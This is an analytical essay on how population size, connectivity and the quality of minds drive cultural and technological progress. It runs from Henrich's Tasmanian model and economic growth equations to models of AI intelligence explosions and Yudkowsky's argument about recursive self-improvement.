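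For this curve, the average lies 0.577*β* above the most common value, and the best of *N* people can be expected to lie *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*) above it, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person therefore exceeds the average by *β* ln *N*. When the next generation copies that person, its average ends up *α* − 0.577*β* below the master. Subtracting this loss from the master's lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

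change = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Henrich's later paper, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), describes a hypothetical grandmaster of archery who scores 150 on a test and trains 1,000 novices. Their most common score is 30, which is 120 below hers (*α*), and the spread of their scores (*β*) is 20. The best of the 1,000 should score about 180 and can become the next grandmaster. If the class had only ten novices, the best would score about 88, and the best of the ten she then trained would score about 25. The novices in the small class are just as talented, but there are too few of them for one to do exceptionally well.

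Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens at

*N* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

If *α*/*β* is 7, the exponent is 6.423 and *N* is about 616. A society with fewer learners than that will gradually lose the skill, and one with more will improve it.

| Difficulty of the skill, *α*/*β* | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A society that shrinks from 1,000 learners to 500 should therefore lose skills of difficulty 7 while continuing to improve those of difficulty 5. The decline ends when people settle for a simpler technique they can pass on reliably.

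Progress depends on the logarithm of *N*, so each additional learner helps less than the last. Going from 100 learners to 1,000 speeds up progress by 2.3*β* per generation, and so does going from one million to ten million.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich wanted to explain why Tasmanians had such simple tools when Europeans arrived. People had walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn canoes.

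Some of the difference looked like loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites at around the same time, and European visitors later reported that eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. Meanwhile, their stone tools had become somewhat finer.

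The model predicts this pattern, in which hard skills decay while easier ones improve. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 4,000 people, of whom perhaps 800 could learn any given skill from one another. In the model, that is enough to maintain skills up to a difficulty of 7.3. He assumed that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else, and rejected an earlier archaeologist's description of their history as a "slow strangulation of the mind". When Europeans brought dogs to the island, hunting with them spread quickly.

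The anthropologist Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that Tasmanians had tools good enough for their needs. Complex skills take time to learn, so people may sensibly drop one when they change how they get their food. Henrich replied that a learner cannot know whether boomerangs are worth the trouble without first trying to master one, and that archaeologists have not found the many half-finished bone tools such trials would have left.

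Henrich also compared Tasmanians with other foragers. For each group, he took the most complex tool of each of four food-getting types and added up the parts. Tasmanians scored 7, while the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder climate, scored 23. Groups in colder places generally have more complex tools, and from this trend he calculated that Tasmanians should have scored about 27. The Tiwi, who lived on two isolated islands north of Australia, scored 6 instead of the expected 15. A nearby island group with the same climate but regular contact with the mainland came close to its expected score.

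The comparison makes it hard to believe that Tasmanians had so few tools because their climate required so few, but it is weaker evidence that isolation was the cause. The Andaman Islanders, for instance, scored well above expectation, and Henrich suggested that they might have had contact with Asia, based on a few mentions by medieval travellers. Unless someone measures contact independently, a critic can fairly say that it could be used to explain any result.

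Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made a broader attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end to a point. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building bark canoes and performing long songs and dances, all of which are harder to learn. The fish bones may not be evidence of fishing, since one archaeologist thinks they came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

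Henrich had already answered the point about seals. He wrote that if Tasmanians had never fished, fishing would count as a skill they never developed rather than one they lost, and the contrast with the mainland would remain. That is true, but the contrast does not show that skills decayed, which is the model's most surprising prediction. If Tasmanians lost only bone points, the island is poor evidence for that prediction.

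### Who learns from whom

Vaesen and colleagues also objected that not everyone copies the most skilled person. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In computer simulations where learners copied only a parent or the majority, group size had no effect on skill.

The original paper allowed for some learning from parents. Henrich calculated that if a share *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, the change in skill is *p* times as large but the threshold stays the same. However, his formula holds only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy a parent. If they lose as much as they would when copying the best person, everyone suffers the loss but only a share *p* of learners benefit from the best person's greater skill. With *p* at one half and a difficulty of 7, the threshold then rises from 616 learners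 to roughly 380,000, far more people than lived in Tasmania.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people learn in two stages, first from their parents and later from anyone they see doing better. Among the Aka foragers of central Africa, for example, young people learn from great hunters and respected shamans. They added that models with other copying rules, such as following the majority, also predict an effect of population.

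The two-stage account seems plausible, and it partly rescues the model, because a learner who already has her parent's skill can fall back on it if she copies a master badly. But the exact thresholds depend on untested assumptions. Nobody has measured *α* and *β* for any traditional craft, though Henrich hoped that archaeologists would do so by experiment. Read and Andersson (2018), in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, argue that the model works only with implausibly high levels of skill.

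### Island toolkits

A fairer test would compare many societies whose populations and contact with others are known. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies around the time Europeans arrived. They counted the kinds of tool each society had and the working parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley notes that a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part, while a baited crab trap with a lever counts as 16.

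Among ten Pacific island societies, larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complex ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds with an average of 6.6 parts, while Malekula in Vanuatu, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds with an average of 3.2. The number of kinds rose much more slowly than population, though, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and only about five times as many kinds of tool. Contact with other islands may also have mattered. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people and plenty of contact, had 43 kinds of tool, while the more isolated Manus, with 13,000 people, had 28. But the well-connected Trobriand Islands had only 19, and ten societies are too few to settle the question.

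Results from elsewhere conflict. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Vaesen and colleagues, including Collard, counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Two found an effect of population size and six did not. In four of those six, only the riskiness of the environment was related to tool complexity.

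Henrich and his co-authors answered that the negative studies had used census populations. Foragers often learn from neighbouring groups, so a band of 200 people may belong to a pool of thousands. This is a good reason to discount the negative results, but not a reason to count them as support. The positive results have a different weakness, because larger societies also tend to have more specialists. A full-time canoe builder may make better canoes because she has had more practice, even if she has few other builders to learn from.

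### Arrowheads, knots and paper planes

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2013. The researchers put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game in which they earned points by drawing an arrowhead or a fishing net. The net was worth more but was harder to draw. Everyone first saw both demonstrated. In each of 15 rounds, players drew one of the two, saw how the rest of their group had scored, and could study one other player's method. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen at the start, improved the designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills in use.

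Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups did worse. Relying on this experiment alone would be unwise.

Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2014) ran chains of learners, in which each "generation" of students learned from the one before. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, explains that some students could learn from only one predecessor and others from five. In the first experiment, students taught themselves to recreate a picture with image-editing software. After ten generations, students with five predecessors had improved a great deal, while those with one had not. In the second, the chains began with people trained to tie a set of complicated knots. Skill declined in both kinds of chain, but faster when students had only one predecessor. By the end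 of each experiment, every student with five predecessors outperformed every student with one.

In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) found something similar with jigsaw puzzles. Students who saw three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation got further than their predecessors, while those who saw only one did not.

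But Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, an experiment in which 543 students built paper planes. In the chains, each student looked at one, two or four planes from the previous generation and then built one. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres when students saw one plane and by 0.22 metres when they saw two, but fell by 0.23 metres when they saw four. Students who worked alone and built eight planes in a row improved by 1.38 metres.

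The students who saw four planes had better and more varied planes to copy, but they copied less accurately. Fay and colleagues point out that the students had to study every plane, including the bad ones, whereas participants in Derex's and Muthukrishna's experiments could go straight to the best performer. People can remember only a few things at once, so the extra planes may have made copying harder. In Henrich's terms, raising *N* had also raised *α*. A larger group seems to help only when learners can identify the best work and concentrate on it.

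### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that a society works like a brain whose parts are people. They think most inventions are small improvements, lucky accidents or new combinations of existing ideas, and that rare geniuses matter less than we tend to think. New ideas come faster when people can learn from many others, copy them accurately and differ in what they try. In a simulation in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, two populations that have made different inventions can combine them after they meet to produce inventions neither would have reached alone.

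Pagel drew a gloomier conclusion from the same process. A band of 25 people might need three or four inventive members, but a tribe of several hundred can manage with the same three or four, because everyone else can copy them. As groups grew, he argued, natural selection would have favoured good copiers over people who spent time and energy on inventions that mostly failed. By his argument, the internet would favour copiers even more, because it lets an idea cross the world instantly.

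He offered no measurements to support this. The argument also explains how a large group can get by, but not how fast it can advance. A tribe with 50 inventive members might progress much faster than one with four. The advantage of copying should also shrink as more people copy, because they would have fewer new ideas to copy.

Still, by Pagel's argument, progress would probably speed up if the share of inventive people in a population fell by half while the population grew tenfold. The average person would be less inventive, but there would be five times as many inventive people as before, and all of their inventions could spread. So the growth of civilisation doesn't even rule out that human minds have become worse.

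Pagel also suggested that people come up with new ideas almost at random, in which case Einstein may have been lucky, or have tried more ideas than other people. If it was luck, progress depends mainly on the number of attempts. But a mind that tries more ideas and discards the bad ones faster would be a better mind in the sense that matters here.

### More minds, better connections and better minds

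When the laboratory results appeared, Henrich said that for producing complex tools "it's better to be social than smart", a remark that History News Network's *Bigger groups mean complex cultures* reprinted. He later illustrated this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with two imaginary populations, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. A Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention in her lifetime, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a Butterfly, but Geniuses have one friend each and Butterflies have ten. Anyone has a 50 percent chance of learning the invention from a friend who has it.

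Let *q* be the share of Geniuses who end up with the invention. A tenth of them make it themselves, and the other nine tenths each have a chance of 0.5*q* of getting it from their friend:

*q* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*q*

This gives a *q* of about 18 percent. For the Butterflies, the same reasoning with ten friends gives 99.9 percent.

In this example, connections greatly affect how far an invention spreads but have less effect on how soon it first appears. In a population of 1,000, about 100 Geniuses would make the invention independently in each generation, compared with only one Butterfly. Once an invention has reached nearly everyone, more friends add almost nothing, and the wait for the next one depends on the population's size and inventiveness. Geniuses with ten friends each would do better than either population.

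Henrich's equation separates the same influences. *N* counts only people who can learn from one another, and it rises as the population grows. More people can also produce better tools, which may in turn feed more people, and economists have built this loop into their models of growth. Better connections raise *N* even if the population stays the same. Two islands with 500 learners each would both lose a skill of difficulty 7, but if a regular boat service joined them into a pool of 1,000, they would improve it.

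Brains that learned better would presumably lower *α*, because people would lose less when they copied. In the model, cutting *α*/*β* by a third, from 7 to 4.7, speeds up progress as much as a tenfold increase in population. But nobody knows how much better a brain would have to be to cut the loss by a third. Good teachers and written instructions could also lower *α*.

A record of progress made with unchanged brains shows that better brains weren't necessary for that progress, but it can't show how much they would have added. Two worlds could both have people with brains like ours, yet slightly better brains would halve the loss in copying in one and hardly reduce it in the other. As long as nobody's brain changes, both worlds will have the same arrows, clay tablets and steam engines in the same years.

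If brains did change, their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes at the time. The genetic score for intelligence rose fastest in West Eurasia between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, when writing, cities and long-distance trade were also spreading there. Test scores rose in the twentieth century while the world's population more than tripled and telephones and aeroplanes brought people into closer contact. Faster invention in either period could be due to more people, better connections between them, better minds or any mixture of these.

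The chain experiments leave the same gap, because they varied how many people a student could learn from but not how able the students were. Researchers could partly fill it by comparing chains of equal size, some made up of fast learners and others of slow learners. Even then, they would be testing only differences that already exist between people, and would learn little about minds outside the human range.

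## Growth equations in which brainpower is held fixed

Economists who model growth over thousands of years let the number of people change and the stock of knowledge change, but they usually treat each person's inventiveness as a constant. Their central equation gives the speed at which people add to what is known:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L*^λ *A*^φ

Here *A* is knowledge, usually measured by how much a society can produce from the same land, labour and equipment, and *L* is the number of people looking for new ideas. The exponent *λ* allows for crowding. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, but if it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as many because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they mostly help, as algebra helped physicists, and negative if people make the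 easy discoveries first and leave the hard ones. The remaining term, *δ*, is the productivity of a single researcher.

The constant *δ* represents the premise that brainpower is fixed. In this equation, an inventor in 3000 BCE and one in 1990 differ only in how many colleagues they have and how much others have already discovered.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *δL*^λ/*A*^(1−φ). If *φ* is below 1, a constant number of researchers will produce slower and slower growth, so steady growth needs a growing number of them. The economist Charles Jones introduced this version in the 1990s. He builds on the fact that ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less for others. A better plough design can help a million farmers as easily as ten.

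### More people, more ideas, more food

Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and for almost all of that time their technology hardly advanced. Some researchers think modern brains are only 40,000 years old, but *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that the stagnation is puzzling even then, because progress stayed very slow for tens of thousands of years afterward. If people already had modern brains, they lacked something else that faster progress required.

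Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed that it was people. In the simplest version of his model, both exponents are 1, so the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to population. He combined this with Thomas Malthus's idea that population expands until it has used up any gain in food. When someone invents a better way of farming, incomes rise, more children survive, and incomes fall back to where they were. Population therefore grows in step with knowledge, and the two assumptions together give

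growth rate of population = constant × population

A population of 200 million should grow twice as fast, in percentage terms, as one of 100 million. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Under exponential growth, every doubling would take the same amount of time.

The historical estimates fit this pattern well. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2 percent a year.

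If doubling times keep shrinking in this way, population becomes infinite on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that date as Friday 13 November 2026, a choice Kremer presumes was a joke. That day has now passed, and the population was a little over eight billion.

Kremer's fuller model explains why the pattern broke. Population can grow only so fast, so once knowledge grew faster than that, incomes began to rise permanently. Richer parents then chose to have fewer children. Births had risen with income for most of history, and when they stopped doing so, new ideas no longer led to more births.

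The model's good fit is weak evidence about whether minds improved. Kremer's series begins a million years ago with *Homo erectus*, whose brain was much smaller than ours, yet everyone in the model is assumed to be equally inventive. The model still fits because early growth was so slow that large errors hardly show. For 10,000 BCE, when there were perhaps 4 million people, Kremer's main estimate implies growth of 0.002 percent a year, while the data show about 0.0045 percent. The estimate is off by a factor of about two, but both rates are close to zero compared with the 2 percent of the 1960s. Kremer mentioned biological evolution as one possible reason population before 200 BCE seemed to grow somewhat faster than the model predicts.

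### Separated landmasses

Rising seas at the end of the last ice age provide a better test, because they almost entirely cut off several groups of people from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the groups on larger landmasses should have advanced further. Kremer compared the groups as they were around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage had renewed contact.

| Landmass | Area, million km² | Population around 1500, millions | People per km² |
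|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be one in 24 for the first four landmasses, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

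This is suggestive, but a larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors didn't matter. The model's exact predictions are also poor. When Kremer set inventiveness high enough to match the Old World, the model gave the Americas only about a sixth of their actual population density. That setting was also about six times the inventiveness implied by the world population figures.

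### How good the ancient figures are

Kremer's population estimates from 200 BCE onwards draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Those for earlier dates rely on archaeology and anthropology, and all those before 10,000 BCE come from a single 1960 article. He got similar results with three other sets of estimates, but these may be based on the same guesses, so their agreement provides limited reassurance.

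Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. He found that each time the economy doubled, its growth rate rose by about 46 percent. This feedback is weaker than in Kremer's simple model, where the growth rate would double, but it still leads to infinite output, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman doesn't expect this to happen. He takes it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up sharply or collapse.

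Such dates depend heavily on which centuries the data come from. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that data from the years 0 to 500 predict an explosion between 1700 and 2000, while data from 500 to 1000 predict one around 2100. In an online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a critique of these models, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from "hand-wavy verbal debate".

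### Growth in jumps

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth sped up in a few large jumps, with long periods of steady exponential growth in between. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted three such periods to estimates of world output over two million years. For comparison, he added an earlier period in which the largest animal brains grew exponentially.

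| What grew | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

In each period, the economy grew between 140 and 250 times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to two weeks. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected the economy to start doubling at least every month within a century or so.

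We shouldn't put much weight on that estimate of weeks. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he got 6.3 years by assuming that the shift to industry was still under way. When he added exponential curves together instead, he needed an extra one between farming and industry. In that model, past jumps implied that the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. He also admits that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

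Still, the basic design of the brain was probably complete before farming began, so growth has twice accelerated more than a hundredfold without a new brain design. A large acceleration is therefore not evidence that minds have improved.

### Research is getting harder

Modern data allow a closer look at *φ*. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by nearly 7 percent a year.

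In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. The effort figure is spending on research and other creative work divided by the wages of skilled workers, not a count of scientists. In a 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues also found falling productivity in most of their measures for crops and medicine, and in more than 85 percent of the companies they studied.

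American IQ scores were rising for most of this period. If researchers shared in those gains, their productivity fell even though their trained ability improved. But the number of researchers also grew so much that companies and universities may have had to hire less gifted people, and nobody has separated these effects.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word. Chips became about 32 million times as dense over 25 doublings, and the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first. *Must-Read* asks why anyone should expect each doubling to take the same number of people. The objection to the word is fair, but *φ* is still below 1 for any technology that needs ever more researchers to keep growing exponentially.

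Assuming that *λ* is 1, the draft estimates that *φ* is about 0.8 for chips and −2.4 for the whole economy. It is higher for chips because research effort grew by about 7 percent a year and produced growth of 35 percent a year. In the whole economy, research effort rose by more than 4 percent a year but produced growth of only about 1.5 percent a year.

Kremer had estimated a *φ* of 0.4 and a *λ* of 1.2 for the economy. He treated the whole population as potential inventors, and the population grew much more slowly than research spending. He also assumed that knowledge grows by 2 percent a year when population grows by 1 percent. If he had assumed that knowledge grows by only 1 percent as well, the same equations would have given a *φ* of −0.5 and a *λ* of 1.5.

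### Letting the quality of minds change

To drop the fixed-brain premise, we can add a term *q* for the quality of each mind:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* (*qL*)^λ *A*^φ

A mind with a *q* of 2 does as much research as two minds with a *q* of 1. The models so far fix *q* at 1. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, discusses Kremer's model, aiming to let inventiveness evolve. But evolution is slow, whereas minds that improve themselves would do so by using what they know.

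Suppose, then, that people can turn knowledge into better minds, so that *q* grows as *A*^θ. Doubling knowledge multiplies the quality of each mind by 2^θ. If *θ* is 0, knowledge does nothing for the mind, and if it is 1, quality doubles whenever knowledge does. Putting this into the equation and keeping the number of minds constant gives

d*A*/d*t* = constant × *A*^(λθ + φ)

Growth slows down if *λθ* + *φ* is below 1, is exponential if it equals 1, and is faster than any exponential if it is above 1. The reproduction factor in Yudkowsky's argument for runaway self-improvement has a similar threshold at 1.

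The condition is easier to understand when written as *θ* > (1 − *φ*)/*λ*. The right-hand side is how fast research effort has to grow, relative to knowledge, to keep growth steady. Better minds can replace extra researchers only if their quality rises at least that fast. With the figures for chips, *θ* has to exceed 0.2, so each doubling of knowledge would have to make minds at least 15 percent better. With Kremer's figures, *θ* has to exceed 0.5, so each doubling would have to make minds at least 41 percent better. With the figures for the whole economy, *θ* has to exceed 3.4, so each doubling would have to make minds more than ten times as good.

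The next table is an illustration, not a forecast, and its values of *θ* are invented. In every row, *λ* is 1, the number of minds is constant, and knowledge initially grows by 2 percent a year.

| *φ* | *θ* | *λθ* + *φ* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (chips) | 0 | 0.8 | 37 years | 43 years | 49 years |
| 0.8 (chips) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 31 years | 25 years | 21 years |
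| −2.4 (whole economy) | 0.5 | −1.9 | 111 years | 832 years | 6,200 years |
| −2.4 (whole economy) | 4 | 1.6 | 28 years | 19 years | 12 years |

The same ability to improve minds, a *θ* of 0.5, leads to runaway growth in the second row and near stagnation in the third. In the second row, knowledge would become infinite after 167 years if nothing intervened.

Setting *θ* from the gains in trained ability that came from schooling or iodised salt would count those gains twice, because they happened while economists' data were accumulating and are already part of the measured *φ*. Here *θ* has to stand for improvements in learning machinery, which nobody has yet made deliberately in people.

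The equation also assumes that quality and numbers are interchangeable. One person with a *q* of 100 might solve a problem that 100 ordinary people never would, or might avoid the duplicated work that makes *λ* less than 1. In either case, the equation would understate what better minds can do.

### The same equation for machines

Recent models of an *intelligence explosion*, I. J. Good's term for runaway growth in intelligence as machines design better machines, mostly start from the same equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the usual change. Once AI systems can do all the research, the amount of research labour is

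*L* = *CA*

where *C* is the available computing power, or *compute*, and *A* is now the efficiency of the software. If a program needs half as much compute, twice as many copies can run. Substituting this into the idea equation turns the exponent of *A* into *λ* + *φ*, which is the same as setting *θ* to 1.

That value follows from the definition of efficiency, so no experiment was needed to find it. But the extra copies are no cleverer than the originals, so Ord calls this a labour explosion and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar criticism of models that measure all progress in units of efficiency. It cites work that compares AI research to picking apples, where an AI can reach only up to a certain height. More pickers of the same height will clear the lower branches sooner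 but won't reach the top ones.

With *θ* at 1, growth speeds up if *λ* + *φ* exceeds 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through an example in which the sum is 1.39. Progress would be ten times as fast as at the start after efficiency had doubled about 8.5 times. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, those 8.5 doublings would take about 17 months. If the sum were 0.9, progress would slow down.

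### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and the supply of chips would hardly grow during a short intelligence explosion. Whether that matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes this with an *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*. A high value means researchers can make up for having little compute by planning their experiments better. If *σ* is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless they can also run more experiments.

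The condition for an explosion is again *λ* + *φ* > 1 if *σ* is above 1, but *φ* > 1 if *σ* is below 1. Labour doesn't affect the second condition because a fixed amount of compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve. Whitfill and Wu think a *φ* above 1 is unlikely, since even a constant number of human researchers would then produce explosive growth.

They estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a *σ* of 2.58, which would mean that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. But models also got bigger. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest ones, each experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. On that assumption the estimate is −0.10. A negative *σ* is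 impossible in theory, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The two estimates imply opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is possible, and the data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

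The quality of minds could matter even if experiments are the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu let researchers learn about large models from experiments on small ones, but they hold that skill constant. A better researcher might get the same answer from a much smaller experiment, which would amount to having more compute, while adding copies of the same researcher wouldn't have that effect.

### Time to go round the loop

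The equations so far also assume that each improvement starts to help immediately. Ord argues that this makes infinite growth look too easy. Every loop has a *generation time*, the time it takes to build a better system and put it to work. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. They reach infinite speed after four years, but only because the generation time shrinks towards zero.

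If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth can outrun every exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, because training a new model or building a chip factory takes time however clever the designers are. He suggests that growth might speed up as AI takes over research, settle into a fast exponential, and then level off as the systems approach some limit. If people improved the brain by changing what children inherit, one round would take about 25 years.

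Several of these quantities have not been measured even for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among its open problems the return to research when the economy is off its usual steady path. An explosion would take the economy off that path, but the historical data come mostly from periods when research effort grew gradually.

History therefore puts only loose limits on *λ* and *φ*. The threshold for *θ* ranges from 0.2 for chips to 3.4 for the whole American economy, and it depends on who counts as a researcher. There is no historical evidence on *θ* itself, because no society has used its knowledge to redesign the brains its members learn with.

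## The argument from unchanged brains to runaway self-improvement

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, expected machines to improve the mind itself, which no society has done. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

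This reasoning has a gap, because a machine that designs better machines than any human can may still be unable to design one better than itself. Even if it can, the improvements might shrink with each round until they hardly matter. Good's argument also did not use the history of the human brain, which Eliezer Yudkowsky added about four decades later.

### What people can and cannot improve

In the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2008) grants that people improve themselves to a limited extent through learning, practice and discoveries that make further discoveries easier. But he says people do not improve themselves "in a strong sense", because nobody has rewritten the human brain, which produces all the discoveries and has hardly changed in ten thousand years.

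The same year, Yudkowsky debated the point online with Robin Hanson, the economist who models growth as a series of jumps. Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one post, "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky divides the work of a mind into five levels.

| Level | What it covers | Have people deliberately improved it? |
|---|---|---|
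| Object level | A particular problem, such as building a bridge | Yes, all the time |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Yes |
| Metaknowledge | Ways of making discoveries, such as the scientific method | Yes, now and then |
| Cognitive | The work done by the brain's own circuits, mostly hidden from their owner | No |
| Metacognitive | The process that built the brain, which was natural selection | No |

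In people, influence runs mostly from the bottom of this table to the top. Natural selection produced the brain, which people use to find methods and facts, and they use those to build bridges. Facts and methods also help people find more facts and methods, but they do not change the brain circuits people use to find them. For an AI that understood its own program, designing a better mind would be an ordinary problem, like designing a bridge. It could then use whatever it learned to improve the level that does the learning.

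One reader objected that brains are not constant. Adults grow new cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and blind people who learn Braille come to use more of their brains for their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that by "constant brains" he meant brains that always adapt by the same rules, not brains with fixed wiring. His premise is therefore compatible with the changes Dehaene saw in adults who had learned to read.

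Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the argument in economic terms. The gains from farming, science and computers compounded somewhat like interest, but nobody could reinvest them in larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. He uses the term *returns on cognitive reinvestment* for the unknown amount of further mental improvement a mind gains by investing the results of earlier improvement in better minds.

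Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The learning machinery of the human brain has stayed essentially the same through recorded history.
2. In that time, people have enormously increased what their societies can do by accumulating knowledge, tools and methods.
3. They could not reinvest those gains in the learning machinery.
4. An AI could reinvest its gains in its own learning machinery.
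5. The returns would be high enough, and would come soon enough, for each improvement to lead to more than one further improvement of the same size.
6. Such an AI would therefore improve far faster than humanity ever has.

The claim that an AI could reinvest its gains seems likely, though not in the way Yudkowsky first described. He contrasted brains, which he compared to undocumented spaghetti code, with programs that a machine could read and edit. Today's AI systems consist largely of billions of numbers set by training, and neither their developers nor the systems themselves understand most of these numbers. But both people and AI systems can edit the code that does the training, which is roughly an AI's equivalent of the machinery a person learns with.

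That leaves the size and speed of the returns as the weakest link, and history can bear on them only indirectly.

### Why past growth is not a ceiling

The fixed-brain premise is most useful for showing that past growth rates need not continue once brains themselves change. Yudkowsky supports this with an argument from economics. After the Second World War, economists noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. In the 1970s, the American central bank let inflation rise to bring unemployment down, but employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the old relationship no longer held. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a pattern may not continue after a change in whatever produces it.

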